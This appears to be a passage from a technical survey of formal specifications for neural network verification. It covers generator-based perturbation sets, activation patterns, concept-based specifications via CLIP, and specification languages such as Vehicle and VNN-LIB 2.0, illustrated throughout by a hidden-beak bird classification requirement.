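| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits, shear (slanting) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
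| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These limits are small. Kaulen and colleagues list 792 inputs for a later version of the digit networks, which suggests 784 pixels and eight latent numbers. A vector of eight random draws from a standard normal distribution has an average length of about 2.7. If the original generators used a similar number of latent inputs, even a limit of 0.5 covers only variants close to the average one. A proof for shear at 0.1 therefore covers only slight variations on one typical slant, not slanted digits in general.

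With ordinary training, 62.4% of 500 digits had a proof of robustness to shear at 0.1. Training against small changes to every pixel raised this to 73.8%, and training on generated variants raised it to 86.6%. As with haze and traffic signs, robustness inside an ε-box only partly predicted robustness to a realistic change.

### Generators in the yearly competition

The shear test became a standard benchmark and was still in use in 2026. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes it as a generator joined to a digit classifier, with the perturbation set centred on the average shear that the prior predicts for the digit. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that several tools proved many of these queries in about 4 to 13 seconds each.

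Two other benchmarks use generators that produce a whole scene instead of altering a given picture. In one, described by Kaulen and colleagues, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The generator produces each image from four numbers, two for the aircraft's sideways position and heading and two for other differences in the surroundings. The combined generator and controller have only 203,000 parameters.

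This is similar to the scene descriptions that Seshia and colleagues proposed in 2018, but it uses a trained generator instead of a graphics program. The beak example still has the earlier problem, because a photograph of a real bird comes without such a description.

The other benchmark tests the generator itself. The generator draws a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to show that the estimate stays near the requested distance. The second network acts as a specification network because its estimate is used to judge whether the picture is right. The combined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs, which are the distance and four numbers describing the surroundings.

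### Verifying without the generator

Sending bounds through a large generator and then through the whole classifier is slow, and the bounds get looser at every layer. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, avoid this by leaving the generator out of the query. (LVM stands for latent variable model, a general name for networks that describe pictures by latent numbers.)

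One approach splits the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and the last few layers, which turn the features into an answer. It attaches a small invertible network at the split to convert the features into latent values. The user chooses a set of latent values, and the verifier runs the small network backwards to get the matching features and checks the last layers on them. The approach uses a generator only to train the system and to draw counterexamples.

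Hanspal and Lomuscio define three kinds of set:

- A segment is the straight line between the latent numbers of two pictures, such as a face and its mirror image.
- An axis varies one latent number that training has tied to a particular property, such as glasses or the angle of an object, and keeps the others fixed.
- A region is a small box around the latent numbers of one picture.

An axis for "how much of the beak is hidden" would come closest to the bird requirement. It would need training pictures labeled for this property.

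They compared their method with the usual one on 100 segments for a classifier that labels faces as male or female, using 128 × 128 pictures:

| What the query contains | Activations | Proved | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator and whole classifier | 86,000 | 59 | 0 | 32.8 |
| Deeper generator and whole classifier | about 100,000 | 66 | 12 | 35.3 |
| Largest generator and whole classifier | 475,000 | 0 | 79 | no proofs |
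| Reversed small network and last layers | 64 to 648 | 95 or 96 | 0 | 0.4 to 1.9 |

Generators that produce better images tend to be larger, and the usual method proved nothing with the largest one. The new method also worked for ResNet18, proving 94 to 96 of 100 segments for traffic signs in 2 to 4 seconds each.

The figures in the last row don't show that the classifier is more robust than the other rows suggest, because the sets are different. The query also leaves out most of the classifier. For ResNet18 and traffic signs, the verifier handled two layers with at most about 1,500 activations. The early layers help define the set, but nothing is proved about them. If they turn a photograph of a half-hidden beak into strange features, its latent numbers may fall outside the set, in which case the proof doesn't apply to that photograph.

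Hanspal and Lomuscio anticipate the objection that the tested network partly defines its own specification. They answer that if one regards the early layers and the small network as an independent encoder, the method is equivalent to the usual one, which also needs a trained encoder to choose the latent numbers. This is partly right, but a separately trained encoder doesn't reuse the classifier's layers, so it wouldn't automatically share the classifier's weaknesses.

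Anyone can check whether a given photograph is in the set by running the early layers and the small network on it. If the set is a segment, it will almost never contain the photograph, because a segment is a line in a space with up to 1,024 dimensions. Hanspal and Lomuscio found that pictures of intermediate poses were closer to the line than they were with an untrained model. Regions are thick enough to contain real pictures, but they were much harder to verify. The largest box with any proofs had a tolerance of 0.01, and fewer than 10% of queries at that tolerance succeeded.

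Counterexamples also need to be checked. On the face pictures, only 34% of them were still misclassified after the generator rendered them, but a short search near each of the others always found one that was.

### Generated noise on a radio link

A specification that includes a generator isn't necessarily context-dependent. In *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) study a radio system in which an encoder compresses a picture to between 16 and 64 numbers for transmission, a decoder reconstructs the picture, and a classifier labels the result. An attacker adds noise to the numbers during transmission.

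The attacker has trained a generator to produce harmful noise that looks like ordinary interference. The attacker can't know which picture is being sent, so the generator's only input is a random trigger. This learned rule is uniform because the same noise is possible for every picture.

Le and colleagues first compute the lowest and highest value the generator can produce for each transmitted number, given a limit on the signal's power. These bounds define a box of possible noise. They then remove the generator and verify the encoder, decoder and classifier together for all noise in the box. The query also includes some ordinary interference and a variable amount of blur in the picture. Because the box contains noise the generator can't produce, they check whether a real trigger could have caused any counterexample they find.

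They tested 600 properties, using ten pictures from each of two collections, and proved 263 of them (44%). The size of the summary mattered a great deal. These are the results of the more successful of their two verifiers, with 300 properties for each size:

| Numbers transmitted | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 |
| 64 | 1 | 94 | 205 |

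The table shows that short summaries are easier to verify. It doesn't support Le and colleagues' conclusion that short summaries are more secure, because the verifier found the most counterexamples for the shortest ones.

For the beak, one could also enclose the generator's output in a box. The box would contain every picture the generator produces and many it doesn't, so it would make omissions less likely. But it would also bring back the speckled, unrealistic pictures the generator was meant to exclude.

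### Missing variants and unreal ones

The people who use learned sets know that a generator can omit real variants and draw unreal ones, and they have several replies.

Wu and colleagues point out that a failed verification produces an image, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator produced a nonsensical image. If the generator is at fault, the image shows where it needs more training data. They compare this to industrial practice, in which verification engineers keep revising specifications with the product's developers. They also note that formal specifications rarely match reality exactly, whether or not a network is involved.

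This is a good answer to the objection about unrealistic variants, but it doesn't help with missing ones. If the generator never draws a dark object in front of a beak, there is no strange picture for anyone to notice, and the verifier reports a proof. A successful proof still covers a large class of inputs, as Wu and colleagues say, but the user wants to know whether that class includes the cases that matter.

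Wong and Kolter deal with omissions directly. They require the set to contain, for each real pair, a picture close to the changed version, and they prove that a generator meets this requirement if its training goes well enough. The theorem's limit on u and maximum distance both depend on how well the training went. They add that real networks may not get near the ideal values.

One can also measure the distance on pairs that the generator hasn't seen. The average error was 0.005 for corrupted photographs and 0.006 for changes in lighting. It was 0.11 for digits that had been rotated, shifted and skewed, although a simple formula describes these changes exactly. (An ε-box contains all of its own variants, so its error is zero.) All three figures are averages, so a few variants may be much further away. And because the closest generated picture isn't identical to the real one, a proof about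 the generated picture doesn't strictly cover the real one.

Hanspal and Lomuscio concede that nobody can guarantee that a learned set is complete. They recommend such sets only for changes that are hard to define mathematically, and argue that the realistic alternative is testing, which checks a finite number of pictures and can miss a failure between them. Testing is probably the right comparison for a change such as hiding a bird's beak. A proof over generated pictures covers infinitely many variants, which a test could only sample, but a test on real photographs of birds with hidden beaks can include variants that the generator never learned to produce.

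## Stating the property over the network's internal features

An image classifier turns pixels into class scores by computing thousands of intermediate numbers, which researchers call features. Features in the first layers usually respond to something simple in one part of the picture, such as an edge. Later features tend to respond to things people have words for, such as wheels or fur, wherever they appear. Some researchers have therefore written the precondition over features instead of pixels.

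Stating the property over internal features can also shorten the proof, because a verifier that starts at a late layer skips every layer before it. This accounts for much of the speed of Hanspal and Lomuscio's method, but unlike the methods below, theirs needs a generator during training.

### A small classifier for "the road bends right"

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang et al.) studies a network that Audi developed for automated driving. The network takes a camera image and computes the next point on the car's path and the car's orientation. One requirement was that it never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. Like "beak", "bends strongly to the right" has no usable definition in terms of pixels.

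Their solution, which dates from 2019, is to train a small extra network h, called a characterizer. People label images by whether the road bends strongly to the right, and h learns to reproduce the labels. Its input is the list of values at a late layer of the driving network, whereas the specification networks of Xie and colleagues take the image itself. The verifier then searches for a list of values n at that layer such that

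h(n) = yes, and the remaining layers turn n into "far left".

If no such list exists, no image can produce this combination, because every image produces some list of values at that layer. The verifier doesn't have to analyse the earlier layers.

Most lists of neuron values don't come from any picture of a road. Starting from the pixels has the same problem. When every pixel could range from 0 to 1, the verifier always found counterexamples, but experts rejected them because the images, some of which had no texture, were nothing like what a car's camera records. Cheng and colleagues therefore limited the search to values like those the training images produce. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in the layer. The resulting box was often too large, so in some cases they also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. Together, these bounds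 define a polyhedron that contains the values for all the training images.

A layer with two neurons, n₁ and n₂, shows why the differences matter. Suppose both values stayed between 0 and 1 on the training images, and the characterizer outputs "yes" when n₁ ≥ 0.6. The remaining layers compute a steering value s = 2n₂ − 0.5, where negative numbers mean left and "far left" means s ≤ −0.4. The box contains (0.6, 0), which gives s = −0.5, so the property fails. Now suppose n₂ was never more than 0.4 below n₁ on the training images. Then n₁ ≥ 0.6 implies n₂ ≥ 0.2, so s ≥ −0.1. This proves that the network never steers far left on a right bend, but not that it never steers straight ahead, because (0.6, 0.25) is in the polyhedron and gives s = 0.

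### What the car has to check while driving

This is an assume-guarantee argument. The guarantee is that the network won't suggest "far left" if its feature values lie in the polyhedron and the characterizer outputs "yes". The assumption is that every image the car encounters produces feature values in the polyhedron. Training images can't establish this, because the next image may be unlike all of them.

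Cheng and colleagues therefore add a monitor, a program that checks the assumption for each image during driving and raises a warning when the assumption doesn't hold. The check takes only subtractions and comparisons. In the example, an image with the values (0.9, 0.1) would trigger a warning because the values differ by 0.8, even though each is within its own range. The network's suggestion for that image may still be fine, but the proof doesn't cover it.

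A monitor of this kind cannot check whether the characterizer is right. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a strong right bend and the characterizer misses it. They claim that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaves safely on any training images the characterizer missed.

This number can be misleading when the condition is rare. If 1% of images show a strong right bend, a characterizer that always answers "no" has a γ of only 1%. The property would then hold automatically, giving a "99% guarantee" that covers no bends. The share of bends that the characterizer misses would be a better measure.

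On images from one stretch of a German motorway, in varying weather and lanes, Cheng and colleagues proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead. They suspect that a limitation of the network is the reason, but the polyhedron may also have been too loose. In the example above, no real image is known to produce the values (0.6, 0.25).

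They also tried to train a characterizer for traffic in the adjacent lanes, but it did little better than chance. They attribute this to late layers discarding information that the output doesn't depend on. If so, a late layer can only support conditions about things that affect the network's output.

### Patterns of active neurons

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) looked for a specification that also covers new images. They show a handwritten 1 from the MNIST test set whose closest training image is 0.53 away, measured by the largest change in any pixel. Changing that training image by only 0.2 makes the network classify it as an 8. An ε-box around the training image that is large enough to contain the test image would therefore also contain misclassified images.

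Neural activation patterns use a different kind of similarity, based on which ReLUs are active. A ReLU is active if its input is positive and inactive otherwise. A pattern requires some neurons to be active and others to be inactive, and leaves the rest free. An input follows the pattern if it meets all of these conditions.

To find a pattern for a class, Geng and colleagues run the network on the training images of that class and count how often each neuron is active. The pattern requires a neuron to be active if it was active on at least a share δ of the images, and inactive if it was active on at most 1 − δ. With four neurons and ten images, the result might be:

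| Neuron | Images on which it is active | δ = 1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | active | active |
| 2 | 0 | inactive | inactive |
| 3 | 6 | free | free |
| 4 | 9 | free | active |

The patterns are ⟨1,0,\*,\*⟩ and ⟨1,0,\*,1⟩, where 1 means active, 0 means inactive and \* means free. All ten images follow the first pattern and nine follow the second.

The property to prove is that the network correctly classifies every input that follows the pattern. Suppose the network misclassifies an input that puts the four neurons in the states 1, 0, 1, 0. This input follows ⟨1,0,\*,\*⟩, so the property is false for δ = 1. It doesn't follow ⟨1,0,\*,1⟩, so the property may be true for δ = 0.9. A lower δ makes a proof more likely, but the proof then covers fewer images.

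An ordinary verifier can check such a property. If the pattern requires a ReLU to be active, the verifier replaces that ReLU with the equation "output = input" and the condition that the input isn't negative. This makes the search easier because the verifier no longer has to try both cases for that ReLU.

### The 84% and the tenfold bound

Here are the counts for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images:

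| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network classifies every possible input that follows the pattern as "1", without restricting the inputs to an ε-box. With δ = 1, Marabou found counterexamples even within 0.2 of one training image.

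The 84% coverage is for the digit 1 alone, which has the highest coverage, although the abstract gives it as the share of MNIST data covered. Over all ten digits, 78% of the test images follow the pattern for their class at δ = 0.99. This is less than 99% because δ applies to each neuron separately. Different images break the pattern at different neurons, so the exceptions add up over hundreds of neurons.

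Geng and colleagues also checked whether any input can follow the patterns of two different digits. They could construct such an input for any pair of digits at δ = 1, but proved that none exists for any pair at δ = 0.99.

For CIFAR-10, they combined patterns with ε-boxes, so a proof covers only the inputs in the box that also follow the pattern. They took seven photographs from the 2021 verification competition for which the network was known not to be robust at ε = 0.012. With δ = 0.9, Marabou verified three of the seven at ε = 0.12, and the claim that patterns make the provable bound ten times larger is based on this result. As in the competition, each proof excludes only one of the nine wrong classes. The proofs may also apply to only a small part of each box because δ is low. On MNIST, only 8% of the test images follow their patterns at δ = 0.9.

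A pattern describes how this particular network processes typical images of a 1. The proof therefore shows that the network answers "1" whenever it processes an input in the typical way. The proof doesn't cover the 16% of images of a 1 that the network processes differently, and mistakes are more likely among these. The most direct use of the proof is to certify single answers. Someone who runs the network on a new image can check whether the image follows the pattern and, if it does, rely on the proof.

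### Dropping the unnecessary neurons

Many of the neurons in a pattern turn out to be unnecessary for the proof. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove them one at a time. They start with a pattern for which the verifier has a proof, remove one neuron and run the verifier again. If the proof fails, they restore the neuron. They then repeat the test with the next one.

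From ⟨1,0,\*,1⟩, the procedure might free neuron 1 and get a proof for ⟨\*,0,\*,1⟩. It might then find a counterexample when it also frees neuron 2. It can't free neuron 4, because the misclassified input with the states 1, 0, 1, 0 would then follow the pattern. The final pattern, ⟨\*,0,\*,1⟩, covers every input the original did, as well as those with the states 0, 0, \*, 1.

On a digit network with 1,024 neurons, the effect was large:

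| Digit | Neurons fixed, before and after | Test images covered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.5% → 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 → 491 | 70.1% → 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 → 506 | 75.2% → 97.5% |

The starting coverage for the digit 1 is 70%, compared with 84% in the earlier paper, although both use δ = 0.99. The method took more than 700 runs of the verifier for each digit. A faster version, which frees random groups of neurons at once, needed about 30 runs and covered roughly 93% of the test images.

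Geng and colleagues also applied patterns to ACAS Xu, in the input region for one kind of head-on encounter where the right advice is "weak left". Boxes around three chosen points covered 4% of this region. A pattern from the whole region covered 26%, and a reduced pattern covered 32%.

However, high coverage can't be the only goal, because a pattern, like MaRVeL's maximal regions, comes from the same network it is used to verify. Each neuron that the procedure frees brings the pattern a little closer to the set of all inputs that the network classifies as "0", and a proof for that set would be trivial because the property holds there by definition.

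Such patterns cannot yet be verified for VGG-19, a large image classifier. Geng and colleagues instead estimated them from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that the network misclassifies. The estimated patterns covered about 40% of the training images in each class they examined, and none of the new adversarial examples they generated followed the patterns. The patterns could therefore be used to filter out suspicious inputs, but there is no proof that this filter is reliable.

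### If it's a truck, wheels count for more than ears

Activation patterns have no names, and each characterizer needs its own labelled images. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, wanted specifications in ordinary words. Their language, Conspec, has two basic statements:

- predict(x, c) means that the network assigns class c to the input x.
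- \>(x, con₁, con₂) means that concept con₁ is stronger in x than concept con₂. When x is clear, this becomes con₁ > con₂.

Users can combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and therefore also with "if … then". One example is

predict(truck) → wheels > ears,

which requires the network to have the right reasons for answering "truck". There is also a shorthand, hasCon(x, con), for the statement that con is stronger in x than every other concept on a list. In practice the list contains only concepts that are irrelevant to x.

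Mangal and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to measure how strong a concept is. CLIP turns a picture or a text into a vector of 512 numbers, and training makes a picture's vector point in nearly the same direction as its caption's. For each concept, they average CLIP's vectors for dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get one vector q.

If the specification used CLIP's arrow for the picture, the verifier would have to analyse CLIP as well as the network under test. Mangal and colleagues avoid this by translating the network's own features into CLIP's terms. They split the network into an encoder, which computes a list of features w, and a head, which computes the class scores from w. An affine map, z = Mw + d, then turns w into an approximation of CLIP's arrow for the same picture. They choose the matrix M and the vector d to make the average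 squared error on the training images as small as possible. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between z and q:

strength of con in x = cos(Mw + d, q), where w = encoder(x).

### From cosines to linear constraints

A cosine isn't linear, but a comparison of two cosines can be. By definition, cos(z, q) = z·q / (‖z‖‖q‖), where z·q is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖z‖ is the length of the arrow z. In the comparison wheels > ears, both sides contain the same ‖z‖, so it cancels:

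z·q(wheels) / ‖q(wheels)‖ > z·q(ears) / ‖q(ears)‖.

The concept vectors are known, so this is linear in z, which is linear in w. Mangal and colleagues tested a ResNet18, whose head is a single linear layer. With ten classes, "the network predicts truck" is therefore nine linear inequalities. The queries contain no ReLUs, and an off-the-shelf solver answered each within seconds.

Suppose there are only two features and the map is z = (w₁ + 0.5, w₂). The arrow for wheels is (1, 0), the arrow for ears is (0.6, 0.8), and the network predicts "truck" when w₁ ≥ w₂. Then wheels > ears means z₁ > 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂, which simplifies to w₁ + 0.5 > 2w₂. Whether this can be proved depends heavily on the region. If both features range from 0 to 1, the solver finds the counterexample (1, 1), because 1.5 is less than 2. If w₁ is at least 0.9 and w₂ is at most 0.6, the left side is at least 1.4 and the right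 side is at most 1.2, so the property holds on this smaller region.

### Results on RIVAL10

The experiments used RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes, such as wheels, ears and beak. The ResNet18 classifies 96.7% of the test photographs correctly. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training photographs had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 comparisons like wheels > ears. Mangal and colleagues tried to prove only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training photographs.

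Like Cheng and colleagues, they limited the search to feature values they had observed. They tried a box around the features of all photographs the network classified as trucks, a box around only the correctly classified ones, and 11 smaller boxes for groups of photographs with similar activation patterns. They did the same for cars, with 10 smaller boxes.

The small boxes gave weaker violations than the large ones, and different comparisons held in different boxes. All the comparisons held in only three of the 21 small boxes, each of which contained a single point and so can be checked without a verifier.

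Mangal and colleagues attribute many violations to noise in the boxes, meaning combinations of features that no photograph would produce. This is plausible, as a box with 512 dimensions has an enormous number of corners. Bounding the differences between neurons, which helped Cheng and colleagues, might also help here.

They also say the results demonstrate that "proofs are possible even for very large models". But for ResNet18, the solver analysed only the head, its last layer. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) later studied the same kind of network in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs*. They reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and traced 93% of the errors to the encoder. The changes also altered most of the relevant concept comparisons for trucks. A head that satisfied every Conspec specification would not prevent encoder errors,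 because the features would already be wrong when they reached it.

### How well the map matches CLIP

On test photographs, the affine map has an R² of 0.786, so it accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers. The unexplained variation can matter. In one case, CLIP recognises a plane but ResNet18 classifies it as a ship. When Mangal and colleagues put ResNet18's features through the map, the result is closer to CLIP's arrow for "ship" than to its arrows for the other nine classes.

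Hu and colleagues found such cases in 61 of the 145 photographs that ResNet18 misclassified and CLIP classified correctly. In these 61, the mapped features led to a different class from CLIP's own. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to the encoder, assuming that the map is good. To test this, they scrambled some of the encoder's weights, and their method correctly traced 4,271 of the 4,676 resulting errors to the encoder. But when they scrambled only one block of the encoder, the method wrongly traced most of the errors to the head. A disagreement with CLIP can therefore come from an error in the network or in the map.

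Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, raise another objection to using CLIP: it can be imprecise about terms that differ little visually, such as "circle" and "octagon", and a rule about stop signs depends on that difference. They also point out that Conspec is tied to a single layer, although simple visual concepts may be clearest in earlier layers and fade in later ones. Cheng and colleagues' failure with traffic in adjacent lanes is consistent with such fading.

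Dankworth and Schwalbe's alternative is to attach a small linear detector for each concept to whichever hidden layer suits it, using a modest number of labelled images. A rule such as "red and octagonal → stop sign" then refers to the outputs of these detectors. A counterexample is an input for which the detectors find both red and an octagon but the network doesn't report a stop sign. They propose to search for counterexamples with existing attack methods, which can't prove that none exist. Their paper is a short position paper, and the benefits they expect are still hypotheses.

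### What these methods can say about a hidden beak

Hu and colleagues list "beak" as a relevant concept for the class "bird". A specification of the kind that Mangal and colleagues tried to prove would be

predict(bird) → beak > wheels.

This is nearly the opposite of the beak requirement. If a leaf covers the beak and the network still answers "bird", its features may no longer be closer to "beak" than to "wheels". Answering "bird" would then satisfy the beak requirement but violate the specification.

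Turning the implication round works better:

hasCon(x, wings) and not hasCon(x, beak) → predict(x, bird).

Planes have wings and no beak, so this rule would require the network to classify them as birds. Adding "and not hasCon(x, metallic)" should exclude most planes. The rule then roughly requires the network to recognise birds whose beaks aren't visible. It applies to every picture and needs no rectangles.

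The rule still doesn't fully express the original requirement, which compares two pictures. A Conspec formula is true or false of one input, so it can't refer to the unaltered photograph. Naming the answer "bird" is a reasonable substitute when there are ten broad classes, but with 200 species, someone would have to list concepts that identify each species without its beak.

A characterizer for "the beak is hidden" has a different difficulty. A network that meets the beak requirement perfectly gives the same answer whether or not the beak is visible. If its late layers discard information that doesn't affect the answer, their features may not show whether the beak is hidden. The characterizer would therefore be harder to train the more closely the network met the requirement. An earlier layer would probably still contain the information, but the verifier would then have more layers to analyse.

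One could also collect photographs of sparrows with hidden beaks, find the activation pattern they share, and try to prove that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a sparrow. But the photographs the network gets wrong probably lack this pattern, so the proof wouldn't cover them.

None of these conditions defines how to hide a beak. One could define it in the features by subtracting some multiple of the "beak" direction from w. This would be linear and easy to verify, but covering a real beak is not guaranteed to change the features in this way. A leaf over the beak, for example, also adds a leaf to the photograph. To find out which features the altered photographs produce, one has to start from the pixels, with a mask or a generator, and compute bounds through the whole encoder, whose layers these methods were designed to skip.

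## Extending the specification language

People who verify ordinary software rarely write low-level prover queries by hand. They state requirements in languages such as Dafny and F\*, using functions, conditions and "for all", and a compiler translates these into queries. Users of neural network verifiers have mostly had to write their queries by hand or generate them with their own scripts. Cordeiro and colleagues attribute this to the available specification languages, as do Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*. In their view, a user should write a requirement once, naming the networks and datasets it refers to, and let a compiler produce the queries.

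For the beak requirement, this would mean a language in which someone can write "beak(x)".

### What VNN-LIB 1.0 lacked

The first version of VNN-LIB had several gaps:

- A query could mention only one network and run it only once. Users couldn't compare the network's answers to two pictures, or bring in a second network to find the beak.
- A query couldn't refer to the neurons inside the network, so activation patterns were out of reach.
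- Users couldn't define a function and reuse it, and they had to turn every "for all" into a search for a counterexample by hand.
- A query couldn't refer to a dataset. Cordeiro and colleagues consider this crucial because a network only has to behave well on inputs it could meet in use, and nobody has a formula for those. The usual substitute is a small region around every training example, and there may be hundreds of millions of examples.
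- The format had no official grammar. Roy and colleagues report that verifiers ended up accepting mutually incompatible versions of it. ONNX, the file format for the networks themselves, is also loosely defined. Its documentation explains convolution, the main operation in most image classifiers, in a single sentence.

Benchmark designers worked around some of these gaps by changing the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a controller's output must stay close to a linear function of its input. The format couldn't relate outputs to inputs this way, so the designers added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. Another benchmark, about power grids, has a requirement involving sines and cosines, so its designers built those functions into the network. Designers who needed two networks merged them into one file. The verifier then analyses a file that differs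 from what is deployed, and it can't easily detect when two parts of the file are copies of the same network, so it can't reuse its bounds.

### The embedding gap

Even for a single network, the numbers in a query often differ from the quantities the user has in mind. Suppose the developers of a credit-scoring model rescaled each applicant's age to x₃ = (age − 35)/10 before training. The condition that an applicant is younger than 50 then becomes x₃ < 1.5. A user who forgot the rescaling and wrote x₃ < 50 would set the age limit at 535, so the query would cover applicants of every age.

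Cordeiro and colleagues call this distance between the user's quantities and the network's numbers the embedding gap. It also affects non-numerical inputs. If a network receives "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1, a query can require the input to be exactly 0 or exactly 1, but each choice makes verification much slower, and ten of them give 1,024 combinations. Most people write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. A proof for that range still covers both answers, but a counterexample at 0.97 doesn't correspond to any answer an applicant could give.

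A compiler can translate a condition on the user's quantities by expressing them in terms of the network's values. It has to do this because VNN-LIB has variables only for the networks' own values. In an example from Daggitt and colleagues, the user's quantities are a₀ and a₁, and the network receives their sum x₀ and their difference x₁. To express a₀ > 0, the compiler has to solve the two equations and write 0.5(x₀ + x₁) > 0. The standard method for solving such equations takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, which is about 480 million for a handwritten digit and 3.4 × 10¹⁵ for a picture in the format of VGGNet-16. Their compiler uses the regular structure of most specifications, and in their tests its running time grew only linearly with the size of the input.

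This works for age inputs because the rescaling formula is known. In Seshia and colleagues' scene descriptions, a function R renders a list of facts as an image, so the compiler would have to recover the facts from the pixels. No computer algebra system could do that for a realistic graphics program. If R is itself a neural network, the compiler can avoid the problem by passing R to the verifier as a second network.

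### DNNV, CAISAR and Vehicle

Three tools already let people write specifications at a higher level than queries. DNNV is based on Python. The local robustness example in DNNV's *Examples* takes the network, the image and ε as parameters that the user sets for each run, so one short file works for any image. CAISAR uses a language derived from WhyML, which programmers use to verify ordinary software. Vehicle has its own functional language, in which an array's type includes its size, so the compiler can reject a 28 × 28 image given to a network that expects 32 × 32.

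| | DNNV | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "For all" as a normal part of the language | no | partly | yes |
| One specification for a whole dataset | one image per run in its example | yes | yes |
| Rescaling of inputs | restricted | restricted | any that the compiler can undo |
| Several networks | no | disputed | yes |

The entries on "for all" and rescaling follow Daggitt and colleagues, who built Vehicle's compiler and compare it with its rivals. They write that the other languages allow only one use of one network. Cordeiro and colleagues, who include developers of both CAISAR and Vehicle, say that CAISAR can handle several networks. Both claims could be true if CAISAR merges the networks into one file before calling the verifier.

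CAISAR works with far more verifiers than Vehicle and can use several together. Its release notes mention nnenum and αβ-CROWN, among others. Vehicle offers more before and after verification. It can turn a specification into a training objective, and it can export a proved property to the proof assistant Agda, where a user can prove properties of the larger program that contains the network.

A Vehicle specification also can't put "there exists" inside "for all", because verifiers can only check whether there is an input that meets given conditions. A user therefore couldn't require that, for every photograph, at least one way of hiding the beak leaves the answer unchanged. The beak requirement itself needs only "for all", since the answer must stay the same however the beak is hidden.

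### One specification, a different region for each photograph

Vehicle can already handle the beak requirement for a fixed collection of photographs. The specification below follows a robustness example from Cordeiro and colleagues but adds a dataset of masks. To keep it short, the photographs are greyscale and 28 pixels wide.

```
type Image   = Tensor Rat [28, 28]
type Species = Index 200

@network
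score : Image -> Tensor Rat [200]

@parameter(infer=True)
n : Nat

@dataset
photos : Tensor Image [n]
@dataset
masks : Tensor Image [n]
@dataset
answers : Tensor Species [n]

valid : Image -> Bool
valid x = forall r c . 0 <= x ! r ! c <= 1

wins : Image -> Species -> Bool
wins x s = forall t . t != s => score x ! s > score x ! t

allowed : Image -> Image -> Bool
allowed mask change = forall r c .
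  -(mask ! r ! c) <= change ! r ! c <= mask ! r ! c

keepsAnswer : Image -> Image -> Species -> Bool
keepsAnswer photo mask s = forall change .
  allowed mask change and valid (photo + change) =>
    wins (photo + change) s

@property
beakHidden : Tensor Bool [n]
beakHidden = foreach k .
  keepsAnswer (photos ! k) (masks ! k) (answers ! k)
```

The symbol `!` picks an element, so `masks ! k` is the mask for photograph k, with 1 on the beak and 0 elsewhere. The last line produces a separate true-or-false result for each photograph.

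The compiler turns each result into a search for a harmful `change`. The network receives x = photo + change, so the compiler replaces `change` with x − photo, which leaves only conditions on the network's input. A beak pixel of brightness 0.50 must then satisfy −1 ≤ x − 0.50 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. A pixel of the same brightness outside the beak must satisfy 0 ≤ x − 0.50 ≤ 0, which keeps it at 0.50.

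This weakens Elboher and colleagues' claim that specification languages need a property defined uniformly for all inputs. The rule's text is the same for every photograph, but the regions differ because the masks differ. The rule also requires the correct species, whereas their generated queries only require an unchanged answer. But the specification covers only the n photographs in the files, and someone must first make the masks, by hand or with a detector such as Grounding DINO.

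### What changed in VNN-LIB 2.0

A better language is of limited use if its compiler must target a format that allows only one network. Matthew Daggitt, who also works on Vehicle, circulated a draft of version 2.0 of the format in July 2025 in *Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (2025). The draft was largely the work of two master's students, Ann Roy and Allen Antony. Daggitt announced the finished standard on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025), and the 2026 competition was the first to use it.

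A query now begins by declaring any number of networks, with a name, a numeric type and a size for every input and output. The keyword `equal-to` specifies that two declarations refer to the same network, and `isomorphic-to` specifies that two networks have the same structure but possibly different weights, as after retraining. A verifier can use this information to transfer bounds from one network to the other. The keyword `declare-hidden` names the values at a chosen layer. A query can therefore express one of Geng and colleagues' activation patterns directly, by requiring some of a ReLU layer's outputs to be positive and others to be 0.

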